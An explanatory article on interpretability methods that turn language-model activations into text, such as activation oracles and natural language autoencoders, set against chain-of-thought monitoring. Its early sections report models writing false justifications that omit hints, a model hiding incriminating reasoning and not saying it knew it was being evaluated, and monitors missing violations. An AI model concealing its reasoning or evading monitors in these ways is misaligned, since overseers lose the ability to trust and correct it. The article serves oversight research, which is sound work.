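# Verbalising residual-stream activations: what it reveals beyond a model's written reasoning, and the limits of its warnings

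## Activations, written reasoning, and what the reasoning leaves out

Verbalising an activation means turning a vector of numbers from inside a language model into plain text. The vector is an intermediate result of the model's computation, taken at one point in a passage and one stage of processing. People can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, have built verbalisers, which are models that take an activation as input and write text about it. The interest comes partly from AI safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their overseers read it for signs of trouble. That reasoning covers only part of the computation behind the answer, and verbalised activations might supply some of the rest.

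### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each layer does two things: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The layer does not overwrite the vector that came in. It adds its own output to it:

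$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes (the notation omits the earlier tokens, which attention also uses). The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, layer 40 can still use information that layer 10 put there, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. An activation here means the value of $h$ at one token and one layer.

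After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass. For a 500-token answer, a model with 60 layers therefore produces 500 readable tokens and about 30,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

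OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly an exception to the single pass through the layers. According to Fortune (2026), it is a looped transformer, which sends the vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to humans.

### What a chain of thought is for

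A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each written token becomes input to every later forward pass, so the model can write down intermediate results and use them later, which allows longer computations than fit in a single pass. Overseers can also read the CoT. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor it for intent to misbehave, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile.

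A model's written reasoning need not include everything that influenced its answer. A token drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the activation that produced it. Training commonly rewards correct answers but gives no extra reward for listing all the influences on them. Attention also lets the model use the prompt directly when it writes the final answer, so a detail of the question can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

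In an invented example, a model sees four solved multiple-choice questions, each with a small black square beside the right option. The fifth question is "Which planet has the shortest day?", with the options (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars and (D) Mercury. The answer is Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours, and the model gets it right without any marks. With a black square beside Mercury, the model answers (D), writing that Mercury lies closest to the Sun and moves fastest around it, so its day must be the shortest. The statements about Mercury's orbit are true, but the conclusion is false, and the model never mentions the square.

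### The hint experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers. They either reordered the options in the solved examples so that the right answer was always (A), or had the user suggest an answer. On 13 hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the bias pointed to a wrong option. The models wrote explanations that supported the wrong answers without mentioning the bias.

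Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, studied the same question in models that had such training. They added hints to test questions, kept the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead treats the 25 percent as a low for some hint types. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for their choices and did not mention using the hints.

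Later work has made the percentages look less solid, because a faithfulness score depends partly on the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored reasoning models with two automatic classifiers. One gave an overall faithfulness of 69.7 percent and the other 82.6 percent, with most of the disagreement on two kinds of hint. It also matters which text is examined, since by a rough keyword count the models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user.

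### Does silence about a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

A more basic objection, from Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They argue that it can do this and still omit a factor, as any summary does.

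They began by reproducing the usual result. They tested three small models on three question sets, using three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares like those in the planet example. Whenever a hint changed the answer, a judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. In every combination, at least 80 percent of the texts did not. The squares seldom changed an answer (69 times in 2,376 questions for one model), and when they did, the reasoning almost never mentioned them. Across all five models the pair eventually tested, the reasoning omitted them in 683 of 689 cases. The true number of mentions may well be higher, since the judge caught only 31 percent of the mentions that people found in a hand-checked sample.

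Then they put the silent texts through other tests:

- **Filler tokens.** Replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. Under the black-squares hint this happened for up to about 60 percent of the silent texts from one small model and 72 percent from Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model. Elsewhere the rate was far lower: 1 in 471 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the metadata hint.
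- **Unlearning.** Retrain the model to forget one written step and see whether its answer changes even when it writes no reasoning. For one Llama model, at least half of the texts that this test could handle contained such a step, on every question set and with every hint.
- **More attempts.** Sample the reasoning many times and estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ samples names the hint. With $n$ samples that follow the hint, $c$ of which name it, the estimate is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, averaged over questions. For the professor's opinion it climbed to nearly 0.9 at $k=16$ in one model, though it stayed below 0.5 in the other two small ones. For black squares it barely moved in most models.

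The last test supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument in the professor example but weakens it for the squares. It would be fair to call the written reasoning "incomplete" if the model would have named the square given a few more tries, but mostly it would not have.

Their best evidence on marked options comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two routes. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the hinted one, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

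$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)]$$

The direct effect is how much the hint changes the model's answer when the reasoning stays as it was written without the hint. The indirect effect is how much the reasoning written with the hint changes the answer once the hint is removed. With black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger. In the planet example, this would mean that the paragraph about Mercury's orbit pushes the model towards (D) even after the square is erased.

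So the written reasoning may contribute to the decision, and Zaman and Srivastava are right that missing hint words do not prove it was added afterwards. They do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful. But this gives an overseer little reassurance, because the Mercury paragraph could pass both the filler-token test and the mediation test and still leave a reader believing that the model had made a mistake in astronomy.

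Developers' accounts suggest that the written reasoning of frontier models is getting harder to use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this lack of control as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there, though the company had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It based these findings largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecast that written reasoning will become harder to use as models scale. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model did not always say so when it was aware of being evaluated.

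More text does not always help the monitor either. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, and other researchers have found settings in which the reasoning helped a monitor, so the result may not apply widely.

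### Instruments for looking at activations directly

Several older tools work on activations without translating them into sentences, and much of the evidence about verbalisers depends on comparisons with them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier for one property. Researchers collect activations from cases with and without the property, say marked and unmarked questions, and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ is high for one group and low for the other. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it.

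A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A penalty keeps most features at zero for any given activation. Researchers do not have to choose a property to look for in advance. They name a feature by looking at the passages in which it is active, so the name is a guess.

Steering changes the activation instead of measuring it. The experimenter adds a vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the residual-stream activation $h$, and the model continues its computation from $h' = h+\alpha v$. If adding the direction for "this option is marked" makes the model choose that option on an unmarked question, the direction has some causal influence on the choice.

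AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the performance of any detector that outputs a number. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for marked questions with an AUC of 0.9 would score the marked question higher in nine out of ten random pairs of marked and unmarked questions. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare positives are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector will raise in use.

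### Three questions about one black square

Suppose an overseer has the planet transcript and access to the activations. She could want to know any of three things.

*Is something unusual?* She might record activations on many ordinary astronomy questions and find that those behind this answer lie well outside the usual range. That is an anomaly signal, a sign that the model's internal state differs from what is normal for such a task. It doesn't identify the cause. Odd formatting, a badly translated question, or a harmless habit of the model's that she had never come across could produce the same difference.

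The trigger of a conditional behaviour is the feature of the input that sets it off. To find it, she has to change the input. She erases the square, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If the answer goes back to Jupiter, the square made the difference. But the trigger might be any mark at all, or a mark that matches the pattern in the four solved examples. She can only tell these apart by moving the square, swapping it for a circle, or removing it from the examples.

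*How does it work inside?* The mechanism is the chain of internal steps by which the input produces the behaviour. Mediation analysis can show her that the influence ran mostly through the written paragraph, but not which layers detected the square, how they linked it to Mercury, or why the result was a sentence about orbital speed. To learn that, she would have to intervene on activations at particular tokens and layers and see which interventions change the answer.

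One of these questions can be answered without the others. The experimenter who drew the square knows exactly what the trigger is but may not know the mechanism. A detector can correctly flag the Mercury answer as abnormal even if nobody has noticed the square. Only an experiment can show whether a verbaliser's text would mention the square.

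## Reading activations through words, prompts and questions

A language model uses its unembedding matrix to turn vectors into scores, or logits, for possible next tokens. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that matrix without any extra training to an activation from an earlier layer, as though the model had to choose its next token there.

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(h_\ell)\big)$$

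$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, and $N$ is the rescaling the model applies to its final vector. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so they add up to 1.

For the planet question with the black square beside Mercury, suppose the vocabulary has only three words and an activation has only two numbers. Let $h=(1,2)$, leave out $N$, and let the rows of the matrix be $(0.5,0)$ for Earth, $(1,0.5)$ for Jupiter and $(0,1.5)$ for Mercury. The scores are then 0.5, 2 and 3, which softmax turns into 6, 25 and 69 percent. An overseer would learn that the model leans towards Mercury at this layer, but nothing about the square, because the output only ranks possible next words.

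The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer encodes words in the same way as the last one, which need not be true. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do to an activation on average. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give a formula that amounts to

$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{x;\;t\le s}\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},\qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

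Here $z_s$ is the final vector at token $s$, and the fraction measures how much $z_s$ changes when the activation at token $t$ changes slightly. The average covers many texts $x$, and both the current token and later ones, so the top-ranked words are those the model is disposed to produce soon, not only the next word. In the toy example, suppose the later layers on average swap the two numbers. Then $J_\ell h$ is $(2,1)$, the scores become 1, 2.5 and 1.5, and Jupiter leads with 63 percent. The activation is the same, but the overseer now reaches the opposite conclusion. Because each layer has one matrix for all texts, the lens can still be wrong about a text that the model processes unusually.

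### Concepts longer than one token

Both lenses list single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to express. Gong, Huang and Wang gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first arrive at "black hole". The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally belong to another phrase, such as "black coffee".

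Their extension, Concept Lens, first takes tokens from the lens's list as possible opening words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the source text in view. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the concept and goes on to state that the capital of France is Paris. Whatever the phrase adds to the activations over the Paris sentence serves as the vector for that phrase. The phrases whose vectors agree best in direction with the original activation rank highest. (Adding up the vectors of the separate words would not work, because "black hole" and "hole black" have the same sum.)

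Gong and colleagues tested this in five models on 2,400 fill-in prompts, each of which implied an intermediate concept without naming it. The right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6 percent of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 percent with the related R-lens. The figure was 21.7 percent for a method that compares the activation with a list of concepts prepared in advance. The scoring was somewhat lenient, since a hit at any layer in a band of middle layers counted. The main difficulty was finding candidates. When the experimenters added the right phrase to the list, it ranked in the top ten for at least 80 percent of prompts in every model.

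The extra words can reveal a difference that the model's answers don't show. In one pair of puzzles, only the first contained contradictory statements, but the model answered both by saying that Noor was the youngest. The readout was "contradiction between the statements" for the first puzzle and "youngest person" for the second. Swapping one concept's vector for another inside the model also shifted its answers towards the new concept, which is evidence that the model uses the concepts the readout names. But only the ranking of the candidate phrases depends on the activation. The model proposes the phrases with access to the source text, so a phrase on the list may be no more than a good guess from that text.

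### Asking an untrained model

SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, get whole phrases or sentences out of an activation by giving it to a language model as part of a prompt. The experimenter writes a prompt that asks for a description, with a placeholder for the thing to be described. While the model processes the prompt, the experimenter substitutes the activation for the placeholder, either at the input or at a middle layer, and the model continues writing. The model that interprets the activation is usually the same one that produced it, with no extra training.

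The method takes little compute and its output is easy to read, but the reader model has not been trained to treat an inserted activation as information. Gong and colleagues cite work showing that familiar word associations can override what the activation carries. If the vector from the planet question encoded both "Mercury" and "the marked option", a Patchscopes reader might write a fluent sentence about the planet closest to the Sun and omit the mark. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models without this training simple yes-or-no questions about activations. The models scored near chance, though the group suspected that the prompt format was partly responsible.

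### Training a reader to answer questions

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed in 2024, trains the reader on examples where the right answer is known. The experimenters give a model a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They collect activations from the conversation and pair them with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and an answer written with knowledge of the system prompt. They then train the reader to give that answer from the activations.

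Karvonen and colleagues extended the approach with activation oracles, which are meant to answer arbitrary questions about activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt gives the activations' layer number, then one placeholder token per activation, then the question. For three activations from layer 18, the prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders.

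LatentQA replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation at the very start of the network, where the token embeddings are. When Karvonen's group did this, the size of the vectors there grew about 20-fold during training, and when they replaced vectors one layer later it grew about 100,000-fold. For their open models they therefore added the activation to the placeholder's vector instead:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

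Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the activation from the model under study, and the double bars denote length. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ without changing its direction, so activations from any layer have a size the oracle can handle. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 still used the replacement method.

The training set had about a million examples. In some 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where an activation came from. Examples of this kind can be made from any text. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 were LatentQA's questions about system prompts. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took only about ten hours on one H100,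 a data-centre chip. More varied data helped in most tests, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

### Secret words and fine-tuned models

The training examples all came from the original models. The main tests used versions of those models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on some narrow behaviour, so the oracle had to find knowledge that was in neither its own training nor the input text.

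In the secret-word test, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about one word without ever writing it. The experimenters demanded the word, collected activations while the model processed the demand, and asked the oracle what the secret word was. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Accuracy depended heavily on which activations the oracle received. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4 percent with the whole sequence and 21.6 percent with a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which choice is better.

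On a second task, where a model secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for earlier interpretability methods. Anthropic notes that this was the only one of the four tasks where the oracle did not lead or tie, because prompting techniques could get the model to reveal its secret without anyone examining its internals.

In a third test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food or board game, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. The oracle's accuracy was about 14 percent with the open models, up from 5 percent without training, and 35 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5. It is unclear how high its accuracy could have been, because the fine-tuned models may not have firmly encoded the facts. They correctly answered more than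 80 percent of open questions about these people, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

The group tested the oracle on models whose fine-tuning data consisted partly of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. They gave the fine-tuned model and the original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, subtracted the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent received ten of the oracle's descriptions, could also question both models, and had to work out what the training had been about. It averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier technique.

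This result only weakly supports the claim in the paper's abstract of recovering "malign propensities". Under the grading rubric, 2 points means that the auditor roughly identified the topic, such as medicine or finance, without saying that the advice was bad. Higher scores may have been impossible, since only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably on questions outside its topic. An auditor could have used the oracle to find which topic to investigate, but would still have had to discover what was wrong with the model's advice.

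### Where oracles go wrong

Small changes to a question can decide whether an oracle appears to work. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then took activations from 16 answers at the point where the model wrote its recommendation, which should make the oracle's task easy, and varied only the question:

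| Question to the oracle | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The sample is small and covers one model and one task, but an auditor using the first wording would have concluded that the activations held no trace of a recommendation the model was writing at that moment. The third wording has a different problem, because an oracle given two options will pick one even without evidence. On activations from unrelated prompts about recipes or philosophy, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. The answer "drive" therefore carried very little information, although "walk" carried some.

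Activation oracles often make up answers to open questions. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the secret-word test on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each. When the oracles wrote freely, they were right 22 to 43 percent of the time. Nearly all the wrong answers named none of the 20 possible words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question. When the experimenters scored each of the 20 words and took the most probable, accuracy rose to between 53 and 65 percent. So the oracles had more information than their free answers showed, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of 20 words to score.

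An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 practically every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. A better guide is how often the same word comes back when the answer is sampled many times. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This left 19 percent of the items, but 94 percent of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 47 percent before filtering.

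The most discouraging results come from researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, who tried the published oracles on safety-related tasks and found them hard to use. Torrielli and colleagues report that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Correct answers were also hard to interpret. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. To control for this, the MATS researchers collected 54 snippets of reasoning that had identical wording in two situations, one where the model had all the facts it needed and one where a fact was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict in both situations for 53 of the 54 snippets, and it never identified the missing fact.

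Bauer's group, also largely from MATS, dispute part of this. The earlier researchers had found little signal when they asked oracles to detect sycophancy, a model's habit of adapting its answer to what the user wants to hear. Bauer and colleagues point out that these oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On their own version of the task, the original oracle was right only half the time, yet its AUC was 0.83 because it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. This is a good argument for scoring oracles by AUC, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because the earlier researchers also reported an AUC, which was 0.60 on 20 prompts with a larger model.

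Bauer and colleagues also tried to improve the oracles. They wrote new training questions about what a model would go on to say in its chain of thought, and took activations from text the model itself had written. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one and inserted them more strongly. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The stronger insertion barely changed that average but raised the score for avoiding false details from 79 to 85 percent. They describe the capability gains as marginal and the usability gains as substantial. Oracles they trained on single tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

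Some faults may be harder to train away. Anthropic warns that an oracle may be too expressive. It might infer from several clues that a user is Irish when the model under study had represented the clues but not made that inference. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which oracles fail to report particular concepts.

For catching misbehaviour, the obvious alternative to an oracle is another model that reads the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared the two on Qwen3.6-27B, with tests for sycophancy, lying, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour. The oracle, a newer one from the research organisation Transluce, had a mean AUC of 0.796, while a larger outside model that saw only the transcript reached 0.828. The transcripts contained no chain of thought, which should have favoured the oracle.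 Some of the tests were small (40 cases for cheating on code), so the gap may not mean much, but nothing here suggests that an oracle should replace ordinary monitoring. Oracles are more useful for questions that can't be answered from the transcript, and for those the auditor needs controls: an unrelated activation, a case with a known answer, and several wordings of the question.

### Text that evokes a direction

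All of these methods produce words about an activation, and somebody then has to judge whether the words are true. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, turned the task around. Their model receives a direction in the residual stream and writes a passage that produces that direction when the original model reads it. The score for a passage $x$ and a direction $v$ is

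$$s(v,x)=\max_t\;\cos\big(v,\,h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$ of the passage. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The group started from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, trained it on pairs of directions and matching texts, and then used reinforcement learning to reward passages with high scores. Nobody has to label what a direction means, and anyone with the original model can check a passage by running it.

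On activations from web text that the model had not seen in training, a single generated passage reached a cosine similarity of 0.80 (after subtracting the average activation), and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in a search through 10 million tokens of real text reached 0.60. The generated passages can also make explicit what the source only implies. For example, one source described a ration book in a drawer and letters that stopped after a telegram, and the generated passage was about a man who had not come back from the war.

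The group tested how often different methods name such an unstated idea, using 102 short passages and 92 factual prompts whose answer depends on an unnamed intermediate step. Each method had eight outputs to name the idea, except the Jacobian lens, which had its top ten tokens per layer. The last row shows results for a natural language autoencoder, which is trained to produce text that lets another model rebuild the activation.

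| Method | Passages | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| Search of real text | 8.8% | 31.5% |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Jacobian lens, eight layers | 15.7% | 41.3% |
| Activation inversion | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 48.0% | 81.5% |

The autoencoder's texts were about four times as long, so they had more chances to mention the right word. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a judge model score the outputs and subtracted chance matches. This cut the autoencoder's lead on the passages to 38 percent against 31 percent, a gap too small to be reliable, but the autoencoder stayed well ahead on the factual prompts.

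A reader given a passage that evokes a direction must still work out which part of the passage matters. Eight passages about war could share a mood, a period or a turn of phrase. The group had this problem when they used a language model to describe sparse-autoencoder features from the generated examples. These descriptions identified only 38 percent of the real passages that activated a feature, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on real text, because the generated examples were too similar. For 11 percent of features, eight attempts were typically not enough to activate the feature. Failures were common for features tied to position, such as those for lists and tables, and rare for features tied to a topic.

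The method also works on directions taken from a model's weights. The group trained 48 small backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Each had one direction that detected the trigger and another that wrote the response into the residual stream. When the trigger was a word such as "Norway" or "violin", 69 percent of the passages generated from the detecting direction named it. That figure counts only the better of the direction's two signs. An auditor would not know which sign that was, and the figure falls to 35 percent when both are included. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the passages named it, while the search through real text found it 5 percent of the time.

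## Natural language autoencoders, step by step

Activation oracles are trained on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. For most activations, nobody knows the right description, so there is none to train on. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by adding a second model, the reconstructor, which predicts the activation from the verbaliser's text alone. A description counts as good if the predicted vector is close to the original.

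Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Fraser-Taliente devised it during a research fellowship there. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens, in 2023.

### Two models joined by text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes three copies of one language model. The first, the model under study, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second becomes the verbaliser and the third the reconstructor.

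The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets describing a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. As in LatentQA, the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding before the first layer. Fraser-Taliente's group scaled the activation to a large, fixed length. For open models, they found that the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer worked well. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

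The reconstructor is the same model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the reading inside a fixed prompt, and its own activation at the last token is the starting point for the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this activation comes from a model that has just read a description inside a prompt, while the original came from a model reading the passage. A learned matrix and a constant vector therefore convert it into a reconstruction of the original. The reconstructor has no access to the passage, so it can only get information about the particular activation it is reconstructing from the reading.

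### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Training minimises the expected squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid h)}\;\lVert h-R_\theta(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation from one fixed layer, $z$ is a reading that the verbaliser $\pi_\phi$ writes for it, and $R_\theta(z)$ is the vector the reconstructor makes from that reading. The first average is over activations from a large body of text, and the second is over the readings the verbaliser might write for the same activation. The group rescales every activation to length 1 beforehand, so an NLA learns only about their directions.

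A raw error is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns the mean activation $\bar h$. For vectors of length 1, it equals $1-\lVert\bar h\rVert^2$. If it is 0.90 and the NLA's error is 0.27, the FVE is $1-0.27/0.90=0.70$. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, perfect reconstruction gives 1, and doing worse than the mean gives a negative value.

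FVE weights every direction in the activation by its variance, regardless of its importance to an overseer, so it doesn't measure how much of the interesting content a reading covers. Suppose that in the planet question from earlier, the black square beside Mercury accounts for 1 percent of the variance, independently of everything else. A reading that leaves out the square then loses at most 0.01 of FVE. An FVE of 0.70 also doesn't mean that 70 percent of the reading is true.

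### One training step

Take the activation at the end of the planet question. The verbaliser writes several readings of it, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and the squared distance from the original is the error. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Reading | Squared error | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz question about planets, answer letter expected next | 0.20 | +1.26 |
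| Astronomy quiz in which one option carries a mark | 0.25 | +0.63 |
| School text about Mercury | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| List of chemical elements | 0.40 | −1.26 |

The reward is the negative of the error. Each reading's relative score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the researchers used for their open models, then makes the first two readings more probable and the last two less probable. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it outputs separate words, and a word can't be shifted slightly to reduce the error.

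In this example, the reading that mentions the mark does worse than one that only predicts an answer letter. The reward has no term for truth, readability or usefulness to an auditor.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It receives the same readings as inputs and the original activation as the target, and takes one small step to reduce the squared error. Both updates use the same batch, and the reconstructor, which is used to score the readings, stays fixed while the verbaliser is updated.

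In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the distance as the reward. They introduced the logarithm because Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, occasionally produces activations far longer than the rest, which caused very large errors. Once they rescaled all activations to length 1, they no longer needed the logarithm for this purpose. In informal tests, training without it was slower but produced substantially better-written readings at the same FVE.

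Progress slows as training goes on. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps raises it about as much as going from 10 to 100.

### Why training needs a warm start and a KL penalty

The loss does not penalise gibberish that the reconstructor can decode. Two unmodified copies of the model also make a poor starting point, because the verbaliser has not been trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word and responds with nonsense. In some early runs that began this way, the text degenerated while the FVE kept rising.

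Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the text up to that point. One snippet, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, ended partway through the Joseon dynasty's name. Claude's description listed the unfinished name, the style of a historical chronicle, and the cabinet meeting the text was about to describe. The verbaliser learns to write such a description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning.

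The second safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. Its full name is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The verbaliser maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(z\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(z\mid h)}\right]$$

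where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the verbaliser as it was after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A sentence that the warm-started verbaliser might well have written costs almost nothing. If training has raised the probability of some odd token from 0.005 to 0.5, that token adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to the divergence. A private code made of such tokens becomes expensive, though not impossible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the penalty kept the readings fluent, but the quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

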